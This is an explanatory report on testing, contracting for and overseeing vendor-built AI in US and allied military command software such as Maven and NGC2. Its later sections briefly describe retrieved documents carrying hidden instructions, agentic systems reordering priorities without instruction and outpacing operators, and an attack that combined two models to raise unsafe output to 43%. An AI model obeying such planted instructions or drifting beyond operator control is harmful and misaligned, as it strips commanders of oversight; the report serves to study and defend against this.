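# Testing and controlling opaque vendor-built AI in military command software

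## What the software is, who builds it and why it is opaque

Command software gathers information from a battlefield and helps commanders plan, decide and direct their forces. Staff officers used to do much of this work with paper maps, radio logs and a separate computer for each kind of information. Armed forces increasingly buy a single platform from a private company, the vendor, which builds, licenses and updates the software. These platforms contain AI models, which are programs that have learned from data to do tasks such as picking out a vehicle in a video, summarising a stack of reports or suggesting a weapon for a target. A military that relies on such a platform has to judge whether it works, both at first and as it changes, often without being able to see or understand what happens inside. This opacity may have technical, contractual or organisational causes.

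Most of the public record is American, and two systems dominate it. The data-analysis company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System. A group of companies led by the defence firm Anduril builds Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the US Army's new battlefield software. NATO and Poland have bought Maven, so there is some European evidence, though much of it is purchase announcements. Much of what outsiders know about either system comes from officials and companies with an interest in praising it.

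### From a sensor to a decision

Suppose a drone films a vehicle at the edge of a wood. In Maven, the video goes to a computer-vision model, which draws a yellow box around the shape and labels it. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. The detection appears on a shared map alongside whatever else the military knows about the place, such as radar returns, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly troops and civilians. When a user selects the target, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or guns that could strike it, taking account of time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all within the platform. This account follows *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The explainer drew on Pentagon demonstrations,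 press reporting and unpublished Palantir documents.

Artillery in NGC2 works similarly. The U.S. Army's *Two divisions team up to transform the Army* describes an exercise in which a data platform sorted targeting reports from different sensors and a program called the Artillery Execution Suite received them. The fire direction centre, the soldiers who calculate how to aim the guns, then worked from those reports. Reports can also pass between services. In early 2026 an Army howitzer fired on a target that the Marine Corps had supplied, using Marine data. Such an exchange had long proved "shockingly difficult", according to Breaking Defense (2026).

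The commander sees a symbol on a map. A sensor, a model, an analyst, several data format conversions and perhaps a ranking algorithm all contribute to it. If the model has labelled a tractor as a missile launcher, or an hour-old position appears as current, the symbol looks the same as a correct one. It therefore matters who owns each step and who can check it.

### The layers and their owners

The U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) divides NGC2 into four layers: transport (the radios and networks), infrastructure, data and applications. A slightly different division, with the models and the users separated out, shows more clearly who owns each part.

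| Layer | What it does | Who typically owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Supply video, radar, signals, troop positions and stock records | Mostly the armed force; some data comes from brokers and the open web |
| Platform | Joins the feeds, shows them on a map and passes work between users | The vendor, which licenses it to the armed force |
| Third-party applications | Do particular jobs, such as planning or drone control | Many separate companies |
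| AI models | Detect objects, answer questions, suggest courses of action | Government agencies for some vision models; AI companies for language models |
| Cloud and networks | Store the data, run the software, carry the messages | Commercial cloud companies and the government |
| User | Confirms, rejects and decides | The armed force |

The model layer has the widest mix of builders. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US intelligence agency for maps and imagery, has produced computer-vision models for Maven. The large language models (systems that read and write ordinary text) were Claude models from Anthropic, a private company, and Maven's users reached them through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026, and CSIS could not establish which models Maven would use next.

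Computing is also a mixed case. Classified networks accept few outside models, and James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, has complained that the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Mazol wants Congress to pay for data centres that the government would own and contractors would run.

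Sources disagree about who owns the Maven platform. Toh and Mullins (2026), in the opinion article *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, write that taxpayers funded Maven's development but that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. The Marine Corps, in an official message quoted by Vincent (2026) in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, calls it "government-owned, contractor-operated" commercial software that holds Defense Department data. Both accounts agree that Palantir does not have sole control of the data. However, *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (U.S. Marine Corps, 2025) announced a contract with Palantir for a software licence, which is evidence against government ownership of the software because an owner does not normally need a licence. "Government-owned" may refer to the particular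 installation and its contents. Only the licence terms could settle who owns the software, which determines what the military may inspect or change.

Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the 4th Infantry Division, the first division to receive NGC2, set up a special staff element to handle integration, data and applications, and left the transport layer to its communications staff. These soldiers are responsible for software whose source code mostly belongs to others.

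### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon initiative to bring AI to troops. American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch, and software that flagged objects of interest was expected to close the gap. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests by its employees, and Palantir took over. From early on, the project worked like a commercial software company. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, developers built prototypes in steps and users tested them throughout, so labelling data, building models and collecting feedback all happened at the same time. This gave users something useful sooner, but it also meant that testers never had a finished version to pass or fail.

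"Maven" still refers to the wider programme, which includes target-recognition models and other work. The Maven Smart System is the platform where people see and use the results. It drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024, and the number has since grown, according to industry sources who spoke to CSIS.

Maven has grown quickly. A May 2024 contract, worth $480 million over five years, was meant to bring the system to thousands of users at five commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the contract ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. Mazol put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and above 100,000 that September, after the war with Iran had begun. In October the Marine Corps told its units at every level to give authorised staff their own accounts. The system has also spread beyond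 intelligence into logistics, force readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). A March 2026 memo ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the defence budget. The memo also put Maven under Stanley's office, which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America.

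Officials and analysts cite three figures for what Maven achieves. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Stanley credits it with helping them strike 13,000 in 38 days. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people at the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. These figures measure speed or staffing, not how often labels were right or whether the people confirming them caught the wrong ones. CSIS says Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but gives no error rate.

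NATO bought its own version on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by the alliance's communications agency, NCIA, said the purchase took six months from stating the requirement, among the quickest in NATO's history. One reason for the speed was that there was no competition. A representative of NATO's military headquarters told Janes, a defence publication, that member states had agreed to buy from Palantir alone and that nine of them already used the software. By November 2026 everyone in Allied Command Operations could use it, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, although the American colonel in charge of the rollout said some mid-level officers would rather stay with PowerPoint. Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making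 with AI* (2026) reported that Poland signed for Maven the same month. The five-year contract is worth $300 million, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (2026).

### Next Generation Command and Control

Maven grew out of intelligence work and serves mainly higher headquarters, though it is spreading to lower ones. NGC2 instead starts with a division and the battalions and gun crews below it. The Army aims to bring information from separate systems for artillery, intelligence, supply and other functions into a common data layer, so that commanders can decide faster than the enemy.

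In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril's team $99.6 million for an 11-month prototype under an other transaction agreement, a flexible kind of contract that is exempt from most standard procurement rules. According to Anduril's own account, republished by Soldier Systems, the company's partners include Palantir and Microsoft, and the targeting process in the first live firing ran entirely on one Anduril product and one Palantir product. Palantir therefore supplies both of the main American systems. For that first firing, in September 2025, the new artillery software arrived on a Sunday night, and soldiers trained on it the next day and then used it live, according to the U.S. Army's *'It's about lethal formations'*.

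By August 2026, NGC2 contained more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, all in one interface built around Anduril's Lattice software (Axios, *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*). The applications cover radio communications, electronic warfare, planning, drones and force tracking. In October, the Army hired Anduril to extend the system to more units, starting with I Corps, under a five-year contract with a ceiling of $1.8 billion (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). It also awarded nine companies a total of $93.6 million to build applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

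The number of applications matters more to a tester than the sums of money. Forty applications form 780 pairs, and any pair that shares data can fail in a way that neither application would alone. Each vendor also updates its software on its own schedule, so the combination soldiers tested one month may no longer exist the next.

### Four sources of opacity

Some of the opacity comes from the models themselves. Engineers train a neural network instead of writing its rules line by line. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network gives good answers on its examples, but no engineer can read those weights as a set of reasons. When a vision model puts a yellow box around a tractor, its makers can inspect every weight and still be unable to say why. Researchers have learned to trace parts of what happens inside such networks, but not enough to certify one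 by reading it. A contract cannot solve this problem, but it can secure the access and computing time needed to test the model's behaviour on thousands of cases, which is a weaker substitute for understanding how it works.

Vendors also make the software opaque by withholding information. They could hand over the source code, which is readable, along with the weights, the training data and the results of their own tests, but commercial firms generally treat all of these as trade secrets. Anthropic, for example, sells the use of Claude but does not publish its weights. Toh and Mullins argue that the military, because it mostly rents its AI, has limited capacity to oversee the models, algorithms and data pipelines that guide its operations. They make this claim in general terms and do not document a refusal in a particular test, but it fits the way these products are sold. A contract can secure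 access to nearly all of this material if the buyer asks before signing, while it still has a choice of suppliers.

Some of the opacity comes from the government's own secrecy rules. Maven runs on classified networks with classified data, so a university laboratory that might find its weaknesses cannot test it on that data. Albon wrote that in 2024 Palantir's head of defence growth declined to tell reporters even which military assets Maven was integrated with. CSIS, whose public explainer is among the fullest available, had to rely in part on company papers that its readers cannot check. A contract cannot declassify anything, but it can help a little by paying for outside evaluators with security clearances and requiring the vendor to admit them.

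Buyers also have too few people who could understand what a vendor showed them. NATO's Vice Admiral Morley told Janes after Maven was installed at two headquarters, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." Morley was talking about using the system, and judging its design is harder. Toh and Mullins trace the American shortage to decades of outsourcing, in which the government shed its own capacity to build and maintain technology and to manage its purchase. A buyer can pay for training courses, manuals and hours of a vendor's engineers, but these don't provide independent judgement, because staff who need the vendor to explain the product cannot tell when the explanation is wrong.

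These causes compound one another. A military that won the right to all of Maven's code would still need cleared engineers to read it, and those engineers would still have to work out how the model's weights produce its outputs.

### The vocabulary of testing

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, while validation means checking that it serves its real purpose. For example, an early version of NGC2's tablet software made troops repeatedly type long, complex passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. If the specification called for strong passwords, the software would have passed verification. But it failed as a tool for soldiers, and commanders pushed the vendors to redesign the login.

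In the United States, the vendor's engineers normally do the first verification, and the programme office that buys the system checks their work with help from government test centres. Each service's operational test organisation does most of the full validation, by having ordinary troops use the system under realistic conditions. For the Army, this organisation is the Army Test and Evaluation Command.

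Testing collects evidence about how a system behaves, and evaluation judges that evidence against criteria set beforehand. For major programmes, the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves operational test plans and reports on the results, independently of the office buying the system.

Announcements use these words more loosely. The Army declared in 2025 that an exercise in March of that year had "validated" the NGC2 approach. Its announcement describes a battalion and its higher headquarters trying out experimental equipment and reporting faster communications and more complete data, but it mentions no criteria that the equipment could have failed. The 4th Infantry Division's later trials produced more detailed evidence, including lost connections and soldiers who kept whiteboard maps as a backup. But the division is helping to develop the system, so its commander's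 verdict, "ready but not done", is not independent.

An authority to operate is formal permission to run a system on a military network. A senior official, called the authorising official, grants it after security assessors have examined the system, and in doing so accepts the residual risk, which is the risk left after testing and fixes. The Army official in charge of modernising command and control told Axios that every NGC2 application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment. These checks address whether an application is safe to connect but do not establish whether its advice is good, so a system can hold a valid authority to operate even if its vision model mistakes tractors for missile launchers.

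## Securing rights to inspect, test and change the software

To find out why a vision model mistakes tractors for missile launchers, an army needs the exact version that made the error, a log of its inputs and some record of its training images. These usually belong to the vendor. The army may also need permission to show the results to an outside expert. Without these, a test team can still run the software and count the errors, but it will struggle to explain them.

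The best time to secure rights to inspect, test and change the software is before signing the contract, while the buyer can still choose among suppliers. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that the contract determines what a supplier must deliver and prove.

### What each buying route gives the buyer

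Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US government contracts, covers products that companies already sell on the open market. Federal agencies most often buy AI under Part 12, according to *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, a Washington Technology article by Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University. These purchases start from the vendor's standard terms, and the regulation limits how far an agency can depart from what other customers get.

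DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR, is stricter still. Under its *227.7202-3 Rights in commercial computer software or commercial computer software documentation*, the government gets only the rights in the licence and must negotiate for any others. *227.7202-1 Policy* (2026) stops the Pentagon from requiring technical information that vendors do not customarily give the public. A buyer can still offer to pay for source code or model weights, but the vendor can refuse.

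Some commercial purchases leave even less room to negotiate. An agency that switches on an AI feature in software it already rents would have to reopen the whole agreement to change the terms for that feature. An agency that orders from a government-wide catalogue inherits whatever terms the central purchasing office accepted. In 2025 the president ordered agencies to buy commercial products as far as practicable, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress.

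Negotiating a contract under FAR Part 15 gives the buyer much more freedom to ask for data, audits and tests. But it is slow, and Tillipman writes that agencies often avoid it for AI. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that contracts under the FAR can take two years to award, by which time the product is no longer new.

An agency can buy "AI as a service" under any of these rules. The vendor runs the model, usually in a cloud, and the customer pays for continuing use. Most of the contracts that GAO examined in depth were for services, and GAO says a service is often the better choice because AI needs constant assessment and upkeep. But the vendor can change the system that the agency is testing. OpenAI, for example, says that its 2026 Pentagon deal is cloud-only and that it keeps "full discretion" over safety filters that it can update.

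The table gives the usual starting positions, which a buyer with money and patience can improve.

| What a tester needs | Commercial licence (FAR Part 12) | Negotiated contract for custom software | AI as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Rarely included | Depends on who paid for it | Stays with the vendor |
| Model weights | Rarely included | Depends on who paid, and on whether the contract names them | Stay on the vendor's servers |
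| Logs | Whatever the product records for every customer | Buyer can specify them | Vendor often holds them |
| Training-data records | Rarely included | Buyer can specify them | Rarely included |
| Right to share or publish test results | Licence may restrict it | Buyer can secure it | Service terms may restrict it |
| Notice of updates | Vendor's usual practice | Buyer can set a notice period | Vendor can change the model centrally, so notice needs a clause |

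Other transaction agreements have no column because they have no default rights, so the buyer gets only what the two sides put in the agreement. That can range from full access to a model to none, depending on how skilled the buyer's negotiators are and how much time they have. The Army bought the NGC2 prototype this way, so outsiders can't infer from a general rule what inspection rights it obtained.

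### Who paid for which part

For custom software, the government's rights depend mainly on who paid to develop it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *227.7203–5 Government rights* (2014) lists three standard classes of rights: unlimited, government-purpose and restricted. Officials apply these to the smallest part they can practicably separate, even a single subroutine, so one product can carry several classes. Commercial software comes under its own licence instead.

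Suppose an army buys a system, here called Lantern. It pays a contractor the full cost of writing the integration code, which converts drone video and radar tracks into a common format and passes them to the AI models. The army therefore has unlimited rights in that code and can read it, change it, give it to a university or have a rival company maintain it.

The army and the contractor shared the cost of a module that ranks weapons against targets, so the army gets government-purpose rights to it. It can use and alter the module freely inside government and pass it to outsiders working for the government, but it cannot let them sell it. Under DFARS, these rights become unlimited after a set period.

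The contractor built Lantern's vision model with its own money, for military customers only, so the army gets restricted rights. Under the 2002 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, these rights let an agency run a program on one computer at a time and transfer it to another agency. A 2023 rule in the Federal Register allows a reasonable number of copies for authorised purposes, but the army still cannot share the model as freely as the integration code. Lantern also includes a language model that its maker sells to businesses everywhere, and the army has only the commercial licence for it.

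Now Lantern starts to label tractors as missile launchers on cloudy days. The army gives the integration code to a university laboratory, which finds that the code compresses the video before it reaches the model. That might be the cause, but confirming it requires running the same footage through the model with and without compression, and checking whether the model was trained on cloudy scenes. The army can run the footage itself if it has a working copy and a way to feed in its own footage, though it may not be able to let the laboratory do so. It cannot check the training without the training records. The army may therefore be unable to establish whether the integration or the model is at fault, even though it paid for the integration and can inspect every line of it.

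A right to use software also doesn't oblige the vendor to deliver it. The army could hold unlimited rights in Lantern's integration code and still have no copy if the contract didn't list the source code as a deliverable.

AI does not fit neatly into these categories. The 2014 definition of "computer software" in the Code of Federal Regulations covers source code, algorithms and related material that would allow someone to recreate the program, but excludes databases. Weights might count as related material, while a set of training images looks more like a database. If the army pays the contractor to retrain the vision model on army footage, the retraining may change numbers throughout the model, leaving no separate part that the army paid for. If the contract names the weights, the training data and any retrained version, the parties avoid arguing about this later.

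### What missing rights have cost

The most detailed evidence on buyers who failed to secure rights comes from hardware. For GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), auditors spent 18 months on five programmes: the F/A-18 and F-35 fighters, the Stryker armoured vehicle, the Littoral Combat Ship and the Virginia-class submarine. They read planning documents and contracts and interviewed programme staff and maintainers. All five programmes suffered from vendor lock-in. Four had an intellectual property strategy, but none of these strategies contained everything Pentagon policy requires.

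GAO deliberately chose programmes with known data-rights problems, so finding lock-in at all five is weak evidence of how common it is. A Pentagon survey of more than 200 programmes, also cited in the review, gives a better idea. Half reported gaps in data or rights that hindered competition or prevented the military from doing its own maintenance.

Two cases show how the costs arise. For over a decade, F/A-18 maintainers have tried and failed to buy the rights to certain radio-frequency cables that only one company can make, so they strip the cables from grounded aircraft. The Army never obtained unlimited rights to the basic Stryker vehicle, and in 2024 it gave the manufacturer a five-year support contract for about $534 million without competition.

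Program offices still had to check the data they bought. Two people in the F/A-18 office sampled 5% of each delivery and sent back the whole batch if they found an error. They rejected 80% of deliveries because the contractor had put the wrong markings on them, such as labels restricting who may see a document. The F-35 office's official deliveries were snapshots and often out of date, so it pays for access to the contractor's own systems to see current data. Command software is most like the F-35 case, because source code delivered once goes out of date when the vendor updates the software. An army that receives updates every few weeks needs continuing access to the vendor's records.

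The Stryker programme also provides the most useful example of success. When the Army bought a new gun system for the vehicle, it scored bidders higher if they offered more generous data rights, and it obtained a complete technical package. The programme had failed for years to get such rights for the basic vehicle. It succeeded with the gun because companies were still competing for the work.

GAO's 2026 review found similar problems in AI purchases. Auditors examined 13 acquisitions at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025, and interviewed the officials responsible. The sample is not representative and much of the evidence comes from the officials themselves, but these officials were mostly describing their own mistakes.

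A team at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) needed a tool for drafting disaster plans in a hurry and ordered it through an existing contract, but then found it could not require the vendor to do testing after the award. Another FEMA team used AI to assess storm damage from aerial images, but could not share the model's outputs with other federal and state agencies because it had not obtained the rights at the start. An army that lacked the same rights could not show a model's mistakes to an ally using the same product.

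GAO also looked at Maven (the vision-model programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, not Palantir's platform). The Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements to move quickly. Officials later found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, because the contracts did not define what those deliverables had to achieve. They have since added measures of model performance. They also held a two-day meeting on data rights with lawyers and contracting staff, and still wanted more training afterwards. One of their better ideas was to give several vendors small contracts and test their products before committing to a large contract, which maintains competition while the buyer learns what to ask for.

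Even a buyer who knows exactly what to ask for may find the price too high. The Army received proposals to license targeting AI for the XM-30, a planned infantry combat vehicle, at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. The total would have exceeded $500 million a year, and the Army refused.

### Why buyers forget to ask

Maven's managers had to learn these lessons for themselves, and none of the four agencies required its staff to record what they learned. The Pentagon has agreed to change this. Official guidance could also remind buyers what to demand. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines how well the guidance does this.

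One study examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's standard process for buying software, using two hypothetical systems. The first was a targeting system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The second, included for comparison, was a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. The study took both through the planning documents that the pathway requires and assessed whether the rules covered what a programme office should do about five concerns. It rated the guidance "Explicit", "Partial" or "Absent".

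The existing rules were generally good enough for the flight planner. For the targeting system, they were rated "Explicit" only on testing, and "Partial" on data and data rights, cybersecurity and traceability, upkeep after fielding, and human oversight. The rules direct a programme to plan for data rights, but not to demand a record of where training data came from, how well people labelled it or which version trained which model. They encourage monitoring, but don't specify when to retrain a model whose performance has slipped. Even the "Explicit" rating for testing depends on supplementary AI guidance that a busy office might overlook.

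The study is limited because one author did all the rating, the two programmes are fictional, and the analysis covers written policy rather than how real offices behave. The pattern still matters for testers because a programme could follow all of the Pentagon's advice on testing AI and then discover that it had never secured the records those tests require. Lugo and Davis observe that where the guidance does not specify what is needed, the government must already know what to ask for.

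The White House budget office offers some of the missing language in a 2025 memorandum on buying AI. It advises agencies to test AI on data that the vendor cannot access and that resembles real use as closely as possible. It also supports contract terms on independent evaluation, returning to an earlier version, and the standards an update must meet before deployment. A military buyer can copy these terms even if the memorandum does not bind a particular classified system.

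### The vendors' case

Vendors have serious reasons to resist granting these rights. Private companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and corporate investment in AI that year exceeded $250 billion, according to Stanford figures that GAO cites. If the weights of a model leak, a company that spent its own money on the model can lose much of that model's value, because anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. Vendors also sell much the same product to many customers, and a special version for one army is expensive to maintain.

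Demanding every possible right can also hurt the buyer. Officials told GAO that programmes unsure of their future needs sometimes ask for more rights than they will use, which raises the price or leads companies not to bid. If the best vendor does not bid, the army has to buy a worse product, even if it gets all the rights it asked for.

Most tests require access to the software rather than ownership of it, and a vendor gives up less by granting access. To measure error rates, an army needs a stable version of the model, its own test data and permission to record the results. It can check the source code for security flaws in a locked room at the vendor's office. The F/A-18 programme negotiated a similar licence when it bought its last aircraft. The government may share some of the data freely, but it must give the manufacturer first refusal on certain work before passing other data to anyone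 else. The company kept a third group of 20 specifications, which a few officials could ask to see when they had a need. An army could accept the same terms for model weights and save its bargaining power for the logs and update notices that it will use every week.

The argument for protecting trade secrets is much weaker for test results. Knowing that a model confuses tractors with launchers in cloudy weather does not help a competitor build one. That knowledge may embarrass the vendor. It could also help an enemy, which is a good reason to classify the result but not to withhold it from allied forces that use the same model.

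### Legal duties, and practice in Britain and Ukraine

Some states also need these rights to obey the law. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its members to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. Britain and Ukraine are members. The United States is not a member but reviews weapons under its own policy.

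This duty may not cover all command software. A program that recommends targets might count as a means or method of warfare, but one that tracks fuel probably does not. The treaty also does not define "new", so it is unclear which software updates require another review. Goussac and Boulanin recommend contracts that require repeated assessments as the system changes and oblige suppliers to share the documents reviewers need.

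A 2024 directive from Britain's Ministry of Defence requires safe and responsible practices in every defence project that includes AI. In November 2025 the ministry began piloting the AI Model Arena, which it developed with the British company Advai to measure models against defence benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The arena could give buyers evidence independent of the vendor, provided contracts require vendors to submit each new version. But Britain's new procurement model, which aims to deliver digital programmes within three years, does not specify how the commitments on responsible AI fit into the faster process.

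Ukraine has gone furthest in favouring speed. Military units choose for themselves from more than 1,000 products, including drones and intelligence systems, on an online market run by Brave1, a state initiative. Products reportedly pass a legal and ethical review first, but little is public about how it works, and the digital ministry has said that it does not intend to regulate AI in defence. A front-line unit cannot realistically negotiate access to source code, so any right to inspect would have to come from the terms on which Brave1 admits a product to the market.

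### Whether contracts can govern military AI

Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the United States relies too heavily on contracts to govern military AI. Writing after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, she says the rules increasingly come from private deals with individual vendors, an arrangement she calls "regulation by contract". These deals bind only the parties that sign them, and the parties can rewrite them quickly without any legislative debate. OpenAI, for example, announced changes to its Pentagon agreement on social media within days, after a public backlash.

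Enforcement is also weak. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that objects to how the government uses its product must usually keep working and seek compensation later. Other transaction agreements fall outside the law that governs those disputes, so the company has only the remedies it negotiated. If the model sits inside another firm's platform, the relevant terms may be in a commercial agreement between the two companies. Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should settle questions such as domestic surveillance and lethal targeting.

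Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company and a German reserve officer, is more hopeful. In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), she argues that governments do not need to wait for new treaties, because they can already influence designs through what they buy. She would exclude any product that fails to meet legal requirements and give extra marks for qualities such as traceability and robustness. The supply contract would then require the manufacturer to accept repeated weapons reviews and make any changes found necessary. She too sees this as a complement to binding law.

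Both arguments can be right, because they concern different uses of a contract. A contract works best when the party that benefits from a clause can also enforce it. Contracts are therefore a reasonable way to obtain evidence about software, since an army that wants logs can withhold payment until the vendor provides them. They are a poor way to decide what the state may do with the software, because the army can reinterpret a limit, agree with the vendor to drop it or find a more obliging vendor.

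The layers of companies that Tillipman describes still create a problem for testers. If the Army gets the right to test a Palantir platform, that right does not by itself bind the company whose model runs inside it. The right has to appear in every agreement down the supply chain.

### Clauses to demand before signing

| Clause | Test that is impossible without it |
|---|---|
| The vendor delivers the source code or lets cleared government engineers read it | Searching the code for security flaws, or tracing an error through it line by line |
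| The buyer can examine the model's weights under agreed controls | Using the model's internal numbers to find inputs that fool it |
| Every version has a label, and the vendor keeps old versions available | Repeating a failed test on the same model, or comparing an update with its predecessor |
| The vendor gives notice of each update and waits for approval | Checking a new version before troops rely on it |
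| The buyer receives logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and user decisions | Reconstructing how a bad recommendation came about |
| The vendor supplies records of where, when and how it collected and labelled training data | Checking whether the test images were also in the training set, or whether the model has ever seen the terrain |
| The vendor may not see or train on the government's test data | Measuring performance on cases the model could not have learned in advance |
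| The contract sets error limits and obliges the vendor to fix failures | An acceptance test that the product can fail |
| The vendor must support testing after the award, at an agreed price | Finding out whether performance declines as the enemy and the terrain change |
| The buyer may use outside evaluators and share results with other agencies and allies | Having someone independent repeat the test |
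| The same rights apply to subcontractors and model suppliers | Testing the whole chain from sensor to recommendation |
| The vendor provides documents for a legal review after each major change | Reassessing whether the changed system can operate lawfully |

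## Stating what must be shown before the system is trusted

An army that has obtained logs, fixed software versions and its own test data still has to decide what its tests should show. "The software works" is not a useful goal, because no test result could contradict it. The usual solution is an assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to claims about how a system will behave in use.

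### Claim, evidence and argument

The assurance case for the vision model that labels vehicles in drone video starts with a claim, for instance that the model finds at least nine in ten missile launchers in daylight video from a particular drone. Testers then gather evidence by showing the model 1,000 clips of launchers that it has never seen, and it finds 940.

Testers must explain why a result on those clips is evidence of how the model will perform on next month's flights. They must give reasons to think that the clips resemble what the drone will film, that the enemy has not changed its camouflage, and that troops will use the version that was tested. They must also defend how they count detections. If the model marks a launcher for a single frame and the analyst never notices, it is doubtful that the model "found" it. If any of these reasons fails, the figure of 940 out of 1,000 no longer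 supports the claim, even though it is still true.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that claims without evidence give confidence with no basis. Testing without stated claims is unfocused, and it produces data that satisfy a process without helping anyone to judge. They worry most about programmes that have both claims and evidence but have never examined the argument between them.

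One of their invented scenarios shows how such a programme can pass every test. An AI system recommends how to reassign units across a theatre of war. Testers can't try every reassignment, so they follow standard practice by grouping the cases they expect to turn out alike and trying one from each group. They treat "move one unit" as a single group. In the test, the system sensibly moves a maintenance unit between two support areas, and it passes. In the field, an hour before the main attack, it reassigns the unit screening that attack and leaves the attacking force exposed. The testers completed their plan and reported the results honestly, but their argument depended on the false, unstated premise that one reassignment is much like another.

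### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

That scenario involves an agentic system, an AI that pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own sources and tools, and keeps a memory. Such systems are coming to command software. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues investigated whether such promises could be kept with existing test methods.

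They screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the document gave enough detail to identify what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system under test, keeping an assumption only if the description stated or directly implied it. To inform and qualify their reading, they also held a dozen 30- to 60-minute interviews with people from operational testing, defence procurement, AI evaluation and military AI policy. They arrived at eight assumptions.

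| What established tests assume | What weakens the assumption in an agentic system |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide the possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | The system composes new actions in pursuit of a goal, so no list of actions is complete |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The system decides which sources to query, and a retrieved document may contain hidden instructions |
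| The connected platforms, tools and services stay fixed | The system can gain tools, databases and further agents after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow, and memory can carry over between trials |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes the behaviour while the version number stays the same |
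| The objective stays fixed from test design through execution | The system reorders its priorities as events unfold, without instruction |
| A part that testers have examined alone remains a reliable guide once it joins a larger system | Agents send each other free text composed on the spot, so no specification of the exchange exists |
| An operator understands the system and has the authority and time to intervene | Shifting behaviour and delegation between agents outpace the operator's understanding and reactions |

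Some of these problems are older than agentic systems. Nobody has tested complex software exhaustively, and ordinary machine-learning models already lose accuracy when the world changes. Agentic systems differ because they act through a chain of steps, so a tester who grades only the final answer will miss an unsafe step that happened to lead to a good result.

The assumption about objectives is perhaps the hardest to repair. If a system raises the priority of fuel convoys, it may have taken account of new intelligence, as the commander wants, or it may have misread the commander's intent. The output is the same in both cases, and Richard and colleagues find no established criterion for telling them apart.

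There is some experimental evidence, though not from military systems, that AI models can be much less safe together than alone. In one experiment, an attacker used two language models in combination. Each model, attacked alone, complied with under 3% of harmful requests, but the combination produced unsafe output 43% of the time. Combined systems can also fail without an attacker. If one agent plans supply, another plans strikes and a third plans reconnaissance, each plan can be sound on its own while all three assume different positions for the same troops.

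### The narrower claims that remain

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim about how a whole agentic system will behave, but they think testers could support ten narrower claims if the methods mature.

Three of the ten things that must be shown concern what the system may do: the military trusts it only for a stated role and context, evaluators can recognise an invalid plan even when the final answer looks acceptable, and software checks every high-consequence action against explicit rules before the action takes effect.

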